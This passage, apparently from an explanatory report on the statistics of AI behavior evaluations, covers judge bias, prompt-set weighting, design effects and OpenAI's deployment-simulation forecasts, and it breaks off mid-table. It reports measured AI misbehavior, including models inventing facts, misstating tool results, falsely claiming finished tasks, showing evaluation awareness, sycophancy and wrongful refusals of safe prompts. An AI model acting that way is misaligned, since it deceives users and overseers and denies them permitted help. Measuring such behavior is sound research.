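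Averaging over judges and instructions does not remove any error they share. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates this with simulated scores in which every model judge favors longer responses. The judges' average score matched human raters at least as well as the humans matched each other, and none of the standard checks of consistency and agreement revealed the bias. The bias showed up only when Kishore checked whether the gap between model and human scores grew with response length.

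A developer can also exploit this variation. Messing simulated developers who submit ten variants of a model to a test with one wording and one judge, then report only the best score. With variation like that in his safety data, picking the best score raised the reported result by about 0.06 on a 0-to-1 scale. When 94% of responses already count as safe, a gain of that size would hide nearly all of the failures.

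### Comparing models with one judge

Some of these errors cancel out in comparisons. If one version of the instructions makes every model look three points worse, the differences between models stay the same. An error remains if a judge is lenient with one model's style and strict with another's. When several models face the same items and judges, the main part of the error variance in their scores is:

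σ²(model × item)/N + σ²(model × judge)/J

The second term doesn't contain N, so adding items can't reduce it. Anand measured it with 350,000 judgments of 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each). The judges scored response quality from 0 to 5. Anand then calculated the share of variation in the systems' average scores that reflected lasting differences between them rather than chance and the choice of judge. By convention, this share should be at least 0.8.

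On questions from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, a single judge would never reach 0.8, no matter how many questions the evaluator added. The limit was 0.60 if the judge could be any of Anand's nine, including a deliberately weak one, and 0.798 if it had to be one of the six current ones. With the current judges, the limits for the other three sets of questions were above 0.8. So one good judge can be enough for comparing models, but the evaluator has to check this for each prompt set.

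Asking the judge which of two responses was better raised the limit to 0.986, because judges then differed very little in which systems they favored. However, a response won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so the evaluator has to run both orders. Anand studied answer quality, and the figures may be quite different for judgments of flattery or harm.

Anand also built a prompt set from items on which the systems' scores differed most. Differences between systems made up 16.6% of the variance in scores on this set, compared with 4.1% to 4.5% on two of the public sets. This makes comparing systems more efficient, but the average score on prompts chosen this way doesn't estimate how well a system would score for any group of users.

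### A fixed set or a population of similar prompts

An evaluator who reports a rate of 20% may mean that the model misbehaved on 20% of the prompts tested, or that it would misbehave on 20% of similar prompts. This is the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy from the first section, applied to behavior.

Suppose a model always misbehaves on 40 of 200 prompts and never on the other 160. Every run of this set will give a rate of exactly 20%. Its rate on similar prompts is still uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, because another 200 prompts might include 30 or 50 that trigger misbehavior, and only testing more prompts would reduce that margin. Now suppose another model has a 20% chance of misbehaving on every prompt. One run of the set gives the same margin of 5.5 points, but ten runs reduce it to about 1.8 because the chance doesn't vary between prompts.

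Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend a generalized linear mixed model for estimating generalized accuracy. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* and *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* use models of the same family. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares how language models answer yes/no questions about 200 research papers, with an adjustment for each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes an adjustment for each prompt because the same prompts recur under several conditions. In its simplest form, the method assumes that model m misbehaves on prompt i with probability p, where:

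log(p / (1 − p)) = αₘ + uᵢ, with uᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

The left side is the log-odds of misbehavior, which turns probabilities between 0 and 1 into numbers of any size. The term αₘ is the model's general tendency to misbehave, and uᵢ measures how strongly prompt i invites misbehavior from all the models. Estimation then takes three steps:

1. The evaluator runs several models on the same prompts, preferably more than once.
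2. Software finds the tendencies αₘ and the variance σ² that best fit the results. A large σ² means that prompts differ a lot.
3. The evaluator averages p over the whole normal distribution of u, including values that no tested prompt happened to have. This average is the estimated rate on similar prompts.

The averaging step matters because the misbehavior rate on a typical prompt can be far from the average rate across prompts. If αₘ is −4 and σ is 2, the model misbehaves 1.8% of the time on a typical prompt, where u is 0. Its average rate across all prompts is about 6.8%, because a minority of prompts with high u account for most of the failures.

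Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 models and three ability benchmarks. According to NIST, when the method's assumptions fitted the data, it gave estimates similar to simple averages but with narrower intervals. It can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one benchmark, models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and questions about logical fallacies. On the table problems, their results were more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more between questions. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra questions on the table task and from extra runs on the fallacy task.

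The normal distribution is a stronger assumption for behavior than for ability. If a model always misbehaves on one narrow kind of request and never on any other, its log-odds don't follow a bell curve, and an average that assumes they do could be badly wrong. The choice of scale also affects how the variance divides among its sources. When Messing analyzed his safety data in log-odds, the share due to disagreement between judges about particular responses rose from 44% to 87%.

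### Who decides what counts as similar?

NIST describes generalized accuracy as performance on "the broader universe of questions similar to those in the benchmark". The calculation treats the benchmark's questions as random draws from that universe. But for most prompt sets, nobody has listed that universe or sampled from it, so the similar prompts are those the same writers might equally well have written from the same list of topics.

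People are not always good at judging which prompts are similar for a model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the 22 models. The new English prompts in *AIR-BENCH Live* cover nearly the same risks as the 2024 edition, but Kimi K2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Random variation in a set of 670 prompts explains about four points of that drop at most, so the new prompts were evidently not drawn from the same universe as the old ones.

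Psychologists have argued about this question for decades. In 1973, Herbert Clark criticized language studies that made comparisons such as how quickly people recognize nouns and verbs. Researchers checked whether their results would hold for new participants but treated the few words they had used as the only words of interest. An apparent difference between nouns and verbs could therefore come from the particular words they had chosen. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy and argued that researchers should treat words as a sample too.

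Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen replied in 1999 that Clark's correction is often too strict. Researchers commonly match words across conditions, for instance by length and frequency, which removes much of the variation that the correction allows for. The equivalent for prompts is to run every model on the same items, or to change a single feature of each item.

Tal Yarkoni's "The generalizability crisis" (2022) extends Clark's argument. In one of its examples, more than 20 laboratories replicated the finding that describing a robber makes witnesses worse at recognizing him. The laboratories all used the same video, so even with thousands of participants they couldn't show whether the effect holds for other videos. Yarkoni calculated that allowing for plausible differences between videos would make the result much less certain. The same weakness affects the 2026 sycophancy project,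 which used only three prompts to test 14 models.

Lakens, Uygun-Tunç and Tunç replied that there is no such crisis. They argued that nobody can define the full set of ways to test a psychological concept, so researchers can't sample from it. Scientists can instead make a general claim and look for settings where it fails.

That reply works better for some claims about AI models than for others. A researcher who claims that removing a system prompt reduces refusals can test the claim on new prompts and drop it if it fails. A behavior rate, however, is an average over a population of prompts, so it is meaningless unless that population is defined. An evaluator who can't say which prompts count as similar should report the rate only for the fixed set.

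Kishore calls the choice of admissible wordings "a substantive decision, not a technical one" and advises researchers to have two experts confirm that the wordings are equivalent before collecting data. For whole prompts, a stronger check is to write down the rules for making the set, have another team make its own set from them, and compare the results on the two sets. If the results differ by more than the intervals allow, the rules don't adequately define a population of prompts.

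### Prompts that share a template

Prompts from the same template, topic or writer tend to produce similar results, so each additional one provides less information than an independent prompt would. Survey researchers measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results on two prompts from the same template. In the decomposition, ρ is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between templates. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

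If 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates, m is 25. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4, as Kaur calculates for the same values. The 1,000 prompts therefore give about as much precision as 294 independent ones. For a behavior rate of 10%, the margin of error is 3.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if all 1,000 were independent.

Generating more prompts from the same templates helps little. With 10,000 prompts from the 40 templates, m is 250 and the set is worth about 386 independent prompts. However many prompts these templates generate, the set can't be worth more than 400, which is 40 divided by ρ. Spreading the original 1,000 prompts over 200 templates would make them worth about 714.

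Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. The refusal test *XSTest* contains 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, and GPT-4 refused 52% of the prompts of one type and 1.3% of the rest. These rates imply a ρ of about 0.4, though this estimate is rough because it depends mostly on the one unusual type. If the ten types are treated as a sample of all the ways a safe request can look dangerous, the 250 prompts are worth only about 24 independent ones. A claim about exactly these ten types in equal numbers needs no correction, because differences between types add no uncertainty to it.

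Kaur warns that the formula is an approximation and recommends methods that model the dependence directly, especially when failures are rare. She also wants evaluators to publish either ρ or the effective sample size, which almost none do. (Weighting reduces the effective sample size in a different way.)

### What an error bar leaves out

An evaluator could include all of these sources in one interval by using several wordings, runs and judges and correcting for shared templates. The interval would still leave out coverage error, because it is calculated only from results on prompts like those in the frame. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that lacks coded hate speech. Its estimates would be precise but would cover only part of toxicity.

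In the earlier example, the frame misses 30% of real use, and the model misbehaves on 1% of the prompts the frame covers and 5% of those it misses, so the true rate is 2.2%. With 10,000 independent prompts from the frame and a perfect judge, the evaluator would report 1%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 1.2%. Another 10,000 prompts from the same frame would narrow the interval but not move it toward 2.2%.

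## Can a prompt set be weighted to match deployment?

Few prompt sets have the same mix of prompts as real use. An evaluator who knows both mixes can correct for the difference by giving some prompts more weight than others. Without this correction, a prediction can be badly wrong. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran 90 prompts 100 times each, averaged the failure rates with all prompts weighted equally, and multiplied the average by a product's expected number of queries to predict incidents. That prediction holds only if the model fails as often, on average, on users' queries as on those 90 prompts.

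### Three descriptions of the same weights

Suppose a set has 600 adversarial prompts, 300 requests for advice and 100 coding tasks. A model fails on 67 of the 1,000, so the raw failure rate is 6.7%. But most messages in deployment are about coding, and very few are adversarial.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts in the set | Failures | Share of deployment | Weight per prompt | Contribution to the weighted rate |
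| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 600 | 60 (10%) | 1% | 0.017 | 0.10 points |
| Advice | 300 | 6 (2%) | 39% | 1.3 | 0.78 points |
| Coding | 100 | 1 (1%) | 60% | 6 | 0.60 points |

The weighted rate is 1.48%. For a product that handles a million messages, that means 14,800 failures instead of 67,000.

Survey researchers call this calculation post-stratification. They divide the sample into strata, which are groups that share some characteristic, estimate the rate in each stratum, and average these rates using each stratum's share of the population:

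weighted rate = Σ Pₖ rₖ

Here Pₖ is the share of deployment in stratum k and rₖ is the failure rate on the test prompts in that stratum.

Inverse-probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each prompt by one divided by its chance of being in the set. If 10,000 of the million messages are adversarial and the set contains 600 of them, each had a 6% chance of inclusion and represents about 17 messages. The set contains 100 of the 600,000 coding messages, so each represents 6,000. These weights are all 1,000 times those in the table, which doesn't change the weighted average.

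A third description uses the density ratio P/Q, a prompt's share of actual use divided by its share of the test. In the notation of the first section:

Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

For coding, the ratio is 60% divided by 10%, or 6. The three methods differ mainly in what the evaluator must know. Post-stratification needs the size of each stratum in deployment, and inverse-probability weighting needs each prompt's chance of being chosen. The density ratio can use any description of the two distributions, including a statistical model that estimates how typical a prompt is of each. *Inference with weights* (Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour, 2026) also treats post-stratification, matching and inverse-probability weights within one framework.

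### When the weighted rate is right

All of these methods require two conditions. Every part of the target population must have had some chance of being in the set, since the density ratio is undefined where Q(x) = 0. Within each stratum, the model must also behave similarly on the prompts in the set and the prompts missing from it. Li cites both conditions from research on applying trial results to other populations.

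The second condition is harder to check because a violation wouldn't show up in the 1,000 results. For example, the 100 coding prompts might be short exercises while users paste in long files, and the model might fail on 4% of users' coding requests instead of 1%. The true failure rate would then be 0.10 + 0.78 + 2.40, or 3.28%, but the weighted rate would still be 1.48%.

A similar mistake about the adversarial prompts would hardly matter, because they make up only 1% of deployment, even though they are most of the test. If the evaluator picked unusually effective attacks, and users' attacks succeed 2% of the time instead of 10%, the true rate is 1.40%. The evaluator would do better to check whether the coding prompts are realistic.

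Weighting can also make an estimate worse. If the model fails on 12% of users' coding requests, the true rate is about 8.1%, which is closer to the raw rate of 6.7% than to the weighted rate. Even perfect weights correct only the mix of prompts. When *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed real conversations, differences between the replay and real use caused more error than changes in the mix did.

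The deployment shares may be wrong too. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) weights its medical and census test data by how common each outcome is in the original datasets, because the true shares are unknown. For heart disease, the resulting share is 55%, which is plausible for a group of patients but not for the public. A wrong share throws off the estimated failure rate by the size of the mistake times the difference between the failure rates involved. If adversarial prompts make up 5% of deployment instead of 1%, and coding makes up 56%, the example's true rate is 1.84% instead of 1.48%.

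### How much precision weighting costs

One coding failure contributes 0.6 percentage points of the 1.48% estimate. Without it, the estimate would be 0.88%, and with a second one it would be 2.08%. Each coding prompt counts 360 times as much as an adversarial prompt, so luck on a few coding prompts can change the estimate a lot.

The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size after weighting:

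effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The weights in the example add up to 10 + 390 + 600, or 1,000. Their squares add up to 0.17 + 507 + 3,600, or about 4,107. Dividing 1,000² by 4,107 gives about 243, so the 1,000 weighted prompts give about as much precision as 243 drawn at random from deployment. The 95% margin of error is roughly 1.5 points, about as large as the estimate.

Weighting on more characteristics usually reduces the effective sample size further. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Weighting them by age and education left an effective sample of about 1,800, and adding industry reduced it to about 1,300. The choice of target population also mattered, because weighting to all American adults would have made the sample less like AI users, who are younger and better educated.

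Kish's formula uses only the weights, so it can overstate the uncertainty. It assumes that results vary equally in every stratum, but in the example nearly all of the heavily weighted coding prompts pass, so their results vary little. Calculating the variance separately in each stratum gives a margin of 1.3 points, about the same as 320 random prompts would give. Hartman and colleagues found that standard errors that account for the weighting variables were up to 30% smaller than the usual ones, and sometimes smaller than those of unweighted estimates. The reduction is greatest when these variables predict the outcome well. They studied comparisons between treated and untreated groups, but the principle also applies to a single rate.

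The formula can also overstate precision, because it ignores that prompts may share a template. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) drew 100 math problems as ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary standard error was about 3.4 percentage points, but the actual spread between such draws was 9.2 points. If the 100 coding prompts, which have the largest weights, came from only ten templates, the result on them could be much less certain than it appears.

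More coding prompts would help more than a better formula. A set with the same total of 1,000 prompts, but split into 600 coding, 390 advice and 10 adversarial, would give a margin of about 0.75 points.

### When a stratum is missing

Now suppose that 10% of messages are in languages the set doesn't contain, and that the table describes the other 90%. If r is the failure rate in the missing languages, then:

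overall rate = 0.9 × 1.48% + 0.1 × r

If r is 0%, the overall rate is 1.33%, and if r is 100%, it is 11.33%. Without more information, the overall rate could be anywhere in between, and reweighting the 1,000 prompts can't narrow this range.

Sensitivity analysis measures how far an assumption would have to be wrong before a conclusion changes. Suppose the developer wants to promise a failure rate of at most 3%. The promise holds unless the model fails on more than 16.7% of messages in the missing languages. That is higher than its failure rate on adversarial prompts, so it may be unlikely enough to justify the promise. But if the failure rate on covered messages is really 2.8%, at the upper end of the 1.3-point margin, the promise holds only if the rate in the missing languages is at most 4.8%, and the developer would need better evidence.

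The same method works for the condition about prompts within a stratum. If no language is missing but users' prompts in each stratum fail up to G times as often as the test prompts there, the overall rate is at most G × 1.48%, so the promise of 3% could fail once G is above about 2. Hartman and colleagues point to similar methods for finding how strong an unmeasured influence must be to change a conclusion.

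A small test can narrow the range more than argument can. If the evaluator runs 100 random prompts in the missing languages and sees two failures, the 95% interval for r is about 0.2% to 7%. Apart from sampling error in the other strata, this narrows the range for the overall rate from ten points to less than one, between about 1.4% and 2.0%.

### What happened when pollsters tried it

The best-known success of weighting is a poll on Microsoft's Xbox platform. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 750,148 interviews with 345,858 Xbox users, conducted in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and 65% of respondents were under 30, compared with 19% of voters. Without weighting, the responses implied a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost the election.

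Wang and colleagues sorted people by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The combinations make 176,256 cells, or about two respondents per cell, so most cells had too few people for a usable average. They therefore used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP):

1. A regression estimates how each characteristic is related to support for Barack Obama. It pulls estimates for small groups toward the average, so a cell with few respondents relies mostly on similar people in other cells.
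2. The regression gives an estimate for every cell, including empty ones.
3. Post-stratification averages the cells according to their shares of the electorate, which came from 2008 exit polls.

On the day before the election, the estimate was within 0.6 points of the national result. State estimates were off by 2.5 points on average. For women aged 65 and over, a group few people would expect to find on Xbox, the estimate was 49.5% for Obama, compared with 48.5% in the exit poll. The paper appeared after the election, but the weights it used were available beforehand.

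An evaluator could use the same method for prompts. With topic, length and language as characteristics, the regression would be:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + a(topic) + b(length) + c(language)

Here p is the chance of misbehavior, α sets its overall level, and the other terms raise or lower it for each topic, length and language. If the model misbehaves on one of five Portuguese tax prompts, the raw rate for that stratum is 20%. The regression would pull that estimate toward the rates for other tax prompts and other Portuguese prompts. This helps with strata that have few prompts, but an estimate for an untested language still depends on the assumption that the language resembles the tested ones.

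Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, got much less encouraging results. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, collected more than 30,000 interviews from three companies whose respondents had volunteered for online surveys. They compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. The unweighted error averaged 8.4 percentage points, and the best combination of weighting methods reduced it by only about 30%, to about 6 points.

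The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to basic demographics reduced the average error by a further 1.4 points. More complicated methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. Raking adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each variable separately. It could also suit prompt sets, because a developer may know how much traffic is in Spanish and how much is about coding but not how much is both.

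The extra variables helped most where they were closely related to the question. For questions about political engagement, weighting on demographics alone reduced an error of 22.3 points by 2.9 points, while weighting on the full set reduced it by 11.7. For questions about personal finance, the extra variables made the estimates slightly worse. Larger samples barely reduced the error on any topic. Going from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews reduced the average margin from 1.8 points to 0.5, but with raking the average error stayed at 6.3 points.

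Mercer and colleagues did not test MRP, which needs a separate model for each question, so their study doesn't contradict the Xbox result. The difference in variables may explain much of the gap between the two results. A person's party and previous vote predict their next vote very well, but they predict health or family life much less well. A behavioral evaluation usually concerns one behavior at a time, as the Xbox poll concerned one choice, but evaluators don't yet have a predictor of misbehavior as good as a previous vote is for the next vote.

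Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) adjusted the Xbox panel for party affiliation and found that much of the apparent movement in opinion came from changes in whether Democrats or Republicans were responding. A developer who tracks a raw failure rate over time could similarly mistake a change in the model's users for a change in the model.

### Sampling unevenly on purpose

Pollsters usually weight to repair a sample they would rather not have. An evaluator who controls the sampling can instead choose an uneven sample and correct for it exactly, because the chance of drawing each item is known. Pinterest uses this approach to measure how many views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi and colleagues describe the daily process:

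1. Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score, s. New posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so that they can still enter the sample.
2. The system combines the score with the post's number of views, C, into a sampling weight, w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε). If ν and γ are both 1, doubling either the views or the score roughly doubles the weight. The small constant ε keeps some chance of selection for posts that look harmless.
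3. For each post, the system draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U) / w. It keeps the posts with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. This takes one pass through the day's posts, without holding tens of millions of them in memory.
4. A language model labels each sampled post as violating the policy (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Pinterest compares these labels with experts' labels and sends a random subset to human reviewers.
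5. The system divides by p, the chance of drawing each post, to undo the uneven sampling:

prevalence = Σ (C × Y / p) / Σ (C / p)

The risk score therefore affects which posts the system labels, but it shouldn't shift the estimate up or down. Pinterest checks this whenever it updates the model that produces the scores. It calculates prevalence with both the old and the new scores, and the two results should agree within their margins of error.

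In three policy areas, this method found 6.0 to 11.4 times as many violations as sampling by views alone did with the same number of labels. Dobi and colleagues warn that when violations are very rare, a few posts with large weights can still change the estimate substantially. The worst case is a widely seen post that breaks the rules but has a low risk score, because the system rarely samples it and gives it a large weight when it does.

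Finding more failures doesn't improve precision by the same factor. Suppose a log of a million messages contains 14,800 failures, and a classifier flags 50,000 messages, including 10,000 of the failures. A random sample of 1,000 messages contains about 15 failures and gives a margin of error of 0.75 percentage points. Drawing 500 flagged and 500 unflagged messages gives about 103 failures, but the margin falls only to 0.62 points. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the classifier missed.

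This design is still worth about 1,480 random messages, more than it contains. Kish's formula would put it at 552, because it counts the uneven weights as a loss and ignores what the classifier has contributed. For a sample designed this way, the evaluator should calculate the margin from the results themselves, as Pinterest does. (Its dashboards also show Kish's figure as a warning about uneven weights.)

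The same approach can reduce the number of human labels needed. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) groups responses by how confident a model judge is in its verdict, estimates the failure rate and the judge's errors in each group, and combines the estimates, weighting each group by its size. The evaluator can then send people more of the responses the judge is unsure about without inflating the estimated failure rate.

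OpenAI has a related method called LASER ("Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively"), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out high-value data for safety evaluation. The classifiers estimate the probability that an item belongs to a category. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to search for conversations similar to ones already known to be interesting, which is useful for finding failures. To estimate a failure rate from such a sample, an evaluator would also have to record each conversation's chance of selection and leave some chance of selecting conversations with low classifier scores.

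Very rare outputs call for a more extreme form of weighting called importance sampling. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that importance sampling estimates can be far off where coverage is lowest.

Uneven sampling requires a log or a pool of tasks to draw from. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that benchmark evaluators should sample randomly with known probabilities, because they decide which tasks to run. It illustrates what happens without such sampling using PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users rated the responses. The bias from self-selection remained as the sample grew. Prediction-powered inference, which combines a small number of real labels with many predicted ones, did not remove the bias either, because the labeled conversations were unrepresentative.

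### Which features make good strata?

A feature is worth weighting on if the model's behavior varies with it and its distribution differs between the prompt set and deployment. The evaluator must also be able to measure it the same way in both.

Topic is the best supported of the obvious variables to weight by. In Anthropic's guidance conversations, sycophancy was much more common when the subject was relationships, and AI companies publish the topics of their traffic. But topic shares differ between products. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall and 33% of those who used AI for coding. Topic can also be too broad. A "privacy" stratum might combine questions about real people with questions about fictional characters, and the fictional ones caused most of GPT-4's wrong refusals in *XSTest*.

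A prompt's language is easy to identify, but many prompt sets contain only English. An evaluator who wants to weight by language therefore usually has to collect prompts in other languages first.

Prompt length is just as easy to measure, and it differs greatly between the public chat logs. Weighting by length is useful only if the model behaves differently on long and short prompts. The evaluator can check this within the prompt set, preferably one topic at a time, since long prompts may also cover different topics than short ones.

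Intent probably matters most for tests of harmful requests, but the prompt often doesn't reveal it. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) gives the example of someone asking for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a July 4th show, doing a school project or building explosives, and the message can be the same in each case. An evaluator can't reliably sort such prompts into strata by intent, either in the test or in the log.

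Even where intent leaves some trace, a classifier's errors can distort the share of a rare stratum. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for such errors:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of messages as adversarial, detects 80% of the adversarial ones, and wrongly flags 1.2% of the rest. The true share of adversarial messages is then about 1%, half the flagged share. About 60% of flagged messages are harmless, so using all flagged messages as the "adversarial" stratum would also understate how often real attacks succeed.

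Earlier models' results on the same prompts may be the closest equivalent of a poll respondent's previous vote. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) used a similar measure for weighting after rewriting benchmark questions in different styles. It discarded rewrites that changed a question's meaning, which could leave easy questions overrepresented. To correct for this, it scored each original question by the average performance of all its models, divided the questions into ten difficulty strata, and weighted the strata back to their original proportions.

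To do this for misbehavior, a developer could run several older models on both the test prompts and a random sample of traffic, then group the prompts by how often those models failed. One run per prompt would be too few. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ran 5,694 harmful requests on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. The overall rate of unsafe responses was almost the same with five runs per prompt (7.50%) as with 150 (7.54%). But many prompts that seemed safe after five runs failed in the longer test, so a group of "safe" prompts based on a short test would include many that sometimes fail.

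## How well do test results predict behavior after release?

The most direct way to check whether a test result generalizes is to forecast a behavior rate before a model's release and then measure that rate in production traffic. OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 study by Marcus Williams, Hannah Sheahan and colleagues. The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The team made its GPT-5.4 forecasts without having seen the outcome, but reconstructed the forecasts for the three earlier releases afterward.

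### Replaying recent conversations

Deployment simulation gives a new model the conversations that users had with its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, it worked as follows:

1. Software picked user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. For each message it kept the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discarded the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
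3. A judge, GPT-5 with fixed instructions, checked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies that showed a given kind was the forecast for it.
4. After the release, the same judge with the same instructions checked GPT-5.4's replies to real users.

Eleven of the 20 categories are disallowed content, such as hate, harassment and sexual content. Eight are forms of deception or evasion, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The last is evaluation awareness.

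Using the same judge before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can hide the judge's errors. If the judge misses half of all hateful replies both times, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true rate.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, enterprise accounts, the API, the coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions apply both to the forecasts and to the production rates used to check them, so a forecast that is accurate for this traffic can still be wrong for people who upload files or companies that build on the model.

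The method also tests only one reply per conversation. A model's misbehavior may change what the user writes next, and a replay doesn't capture that. But in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

The method dates to a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published when the model came out in March, included forecasts from a pilot version of the method. It cited the earlier research as evidence that the method could predict very large increases in misbehavior, despite differences between the replay and real use.

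### Comparison with a set of past failures

OpenAI's usual test for disallowed content is Challenging Prompts, a set of production conversations selected because earlier models responded poorly. The GPT-5.4 system card warns that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic." The set could still show whether a new model is better or worse than the last one, and Williams and colleagues tested this for nine categories over three successive releases.

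Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the production rate would rise or fall in 20 of the 27 cases, and Challenging Prompts did so in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right 12 times and Challenging Prompts seven times. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance.

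The simulation's lead of 12 to seven comes from five cases that only it predicted correctly. Three of them concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on Challenging Prompts, so that set couldn't predict any change. The other two concern help with violent crime. For large changes in every other category, including hate and harassment, the two methods made the same predictions. The evidence for simulation is therefore weaker than the totals suggest, although the inability of Challenging Prompts to detect a change in extremism is a real weakness.

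The table shows two of the categories. The production rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Model | Hate, Challenging Prompts | Hate, production | Violent wrongdoing, Challenging Prompts | Violent wrongdoing, production |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 11.7% | 11.4 | 1.8% | 35.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9% | 38.0 | 4.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1% | 17.8 | 2.1% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 39.0 | 2.9% | 15.9 |

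GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in 5.7% of its responses to Challenging Prompts and in 0.039% of its production replies (39 per 100,000), so the test rate was 146 times the production rate. This ratio can't be used to predict production rates for other categories, because it was 61 for sexual content and more than 1,200 for graphic violence. For non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, GPT-5.4 had no failures on Challenging Prompts but 11.4 per 100,000 replies in production.

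For violent wrongdoing, the two rates moved in opposite directions at every release. With GPT-5.4, for example, the test rate rose from 2.1% to 2.9% while the production rate fell from 24.9 to 15.9. For hate, the two rates moved in the same direction at every release, but over the whole series, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the rate on Challenging Prompts halved while the production rate more than tripled. Part of that rise may come from changes in what users asked.

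Williams and colleagues also tried to convert Challenging Prompts results into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results of the three earlier models:

log(production rate) = α log(test rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's test rate into the formula. Three models are very few for estimating two numbers, α and β, and the fitted line has to be extrapolated far when a new result is unlike the earlier ones. For non-violent wrongdoing, the formula gave 0.7 per 100,000, a sixteenth of the actual rate, while deployment simulation gave 12.0, which was almost right. Simulation scored better in six of the nine categories.

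The Challenging Prompts results were unstable. According to the March system card, GPT-5.2 failed on 2.1% of the hate prompts. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported 7.3% for the same model and warned that values for earlier models may vary. GPT-5.4's rate was 5.7% in both. The March figures therefore show hate increasing from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, as it did in production, but the April figures show it decreasing.

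GPT-5.5 seemed to do much worse, failing on 13.2% of the hate prompts. OpenAI found that the score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. In a sample of ordinary traffic, these requests would probably be too rare to affect the score much. A set of hard cases contains many borderline requests, so one mistake in judging them can change the overall result.

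A test with more realistic conversations can also miss a change. OpenAI tests for emotional reliance, which means encouraging an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, by having a model play a difficult user over many turns. The share of unsafe messages in this test fell from 4.7% with GPT-5.2 to 1.5% with GPT-5.4, but in production it rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000. Deployment simulation also missed the increase, forecasting 10.6 per 100,000.

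### Comparison with no forecast at all

The easiest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that deployment simulation would be more accurate than this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the hypothesis failed. The table shows six of the 20 categories, again as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
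| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
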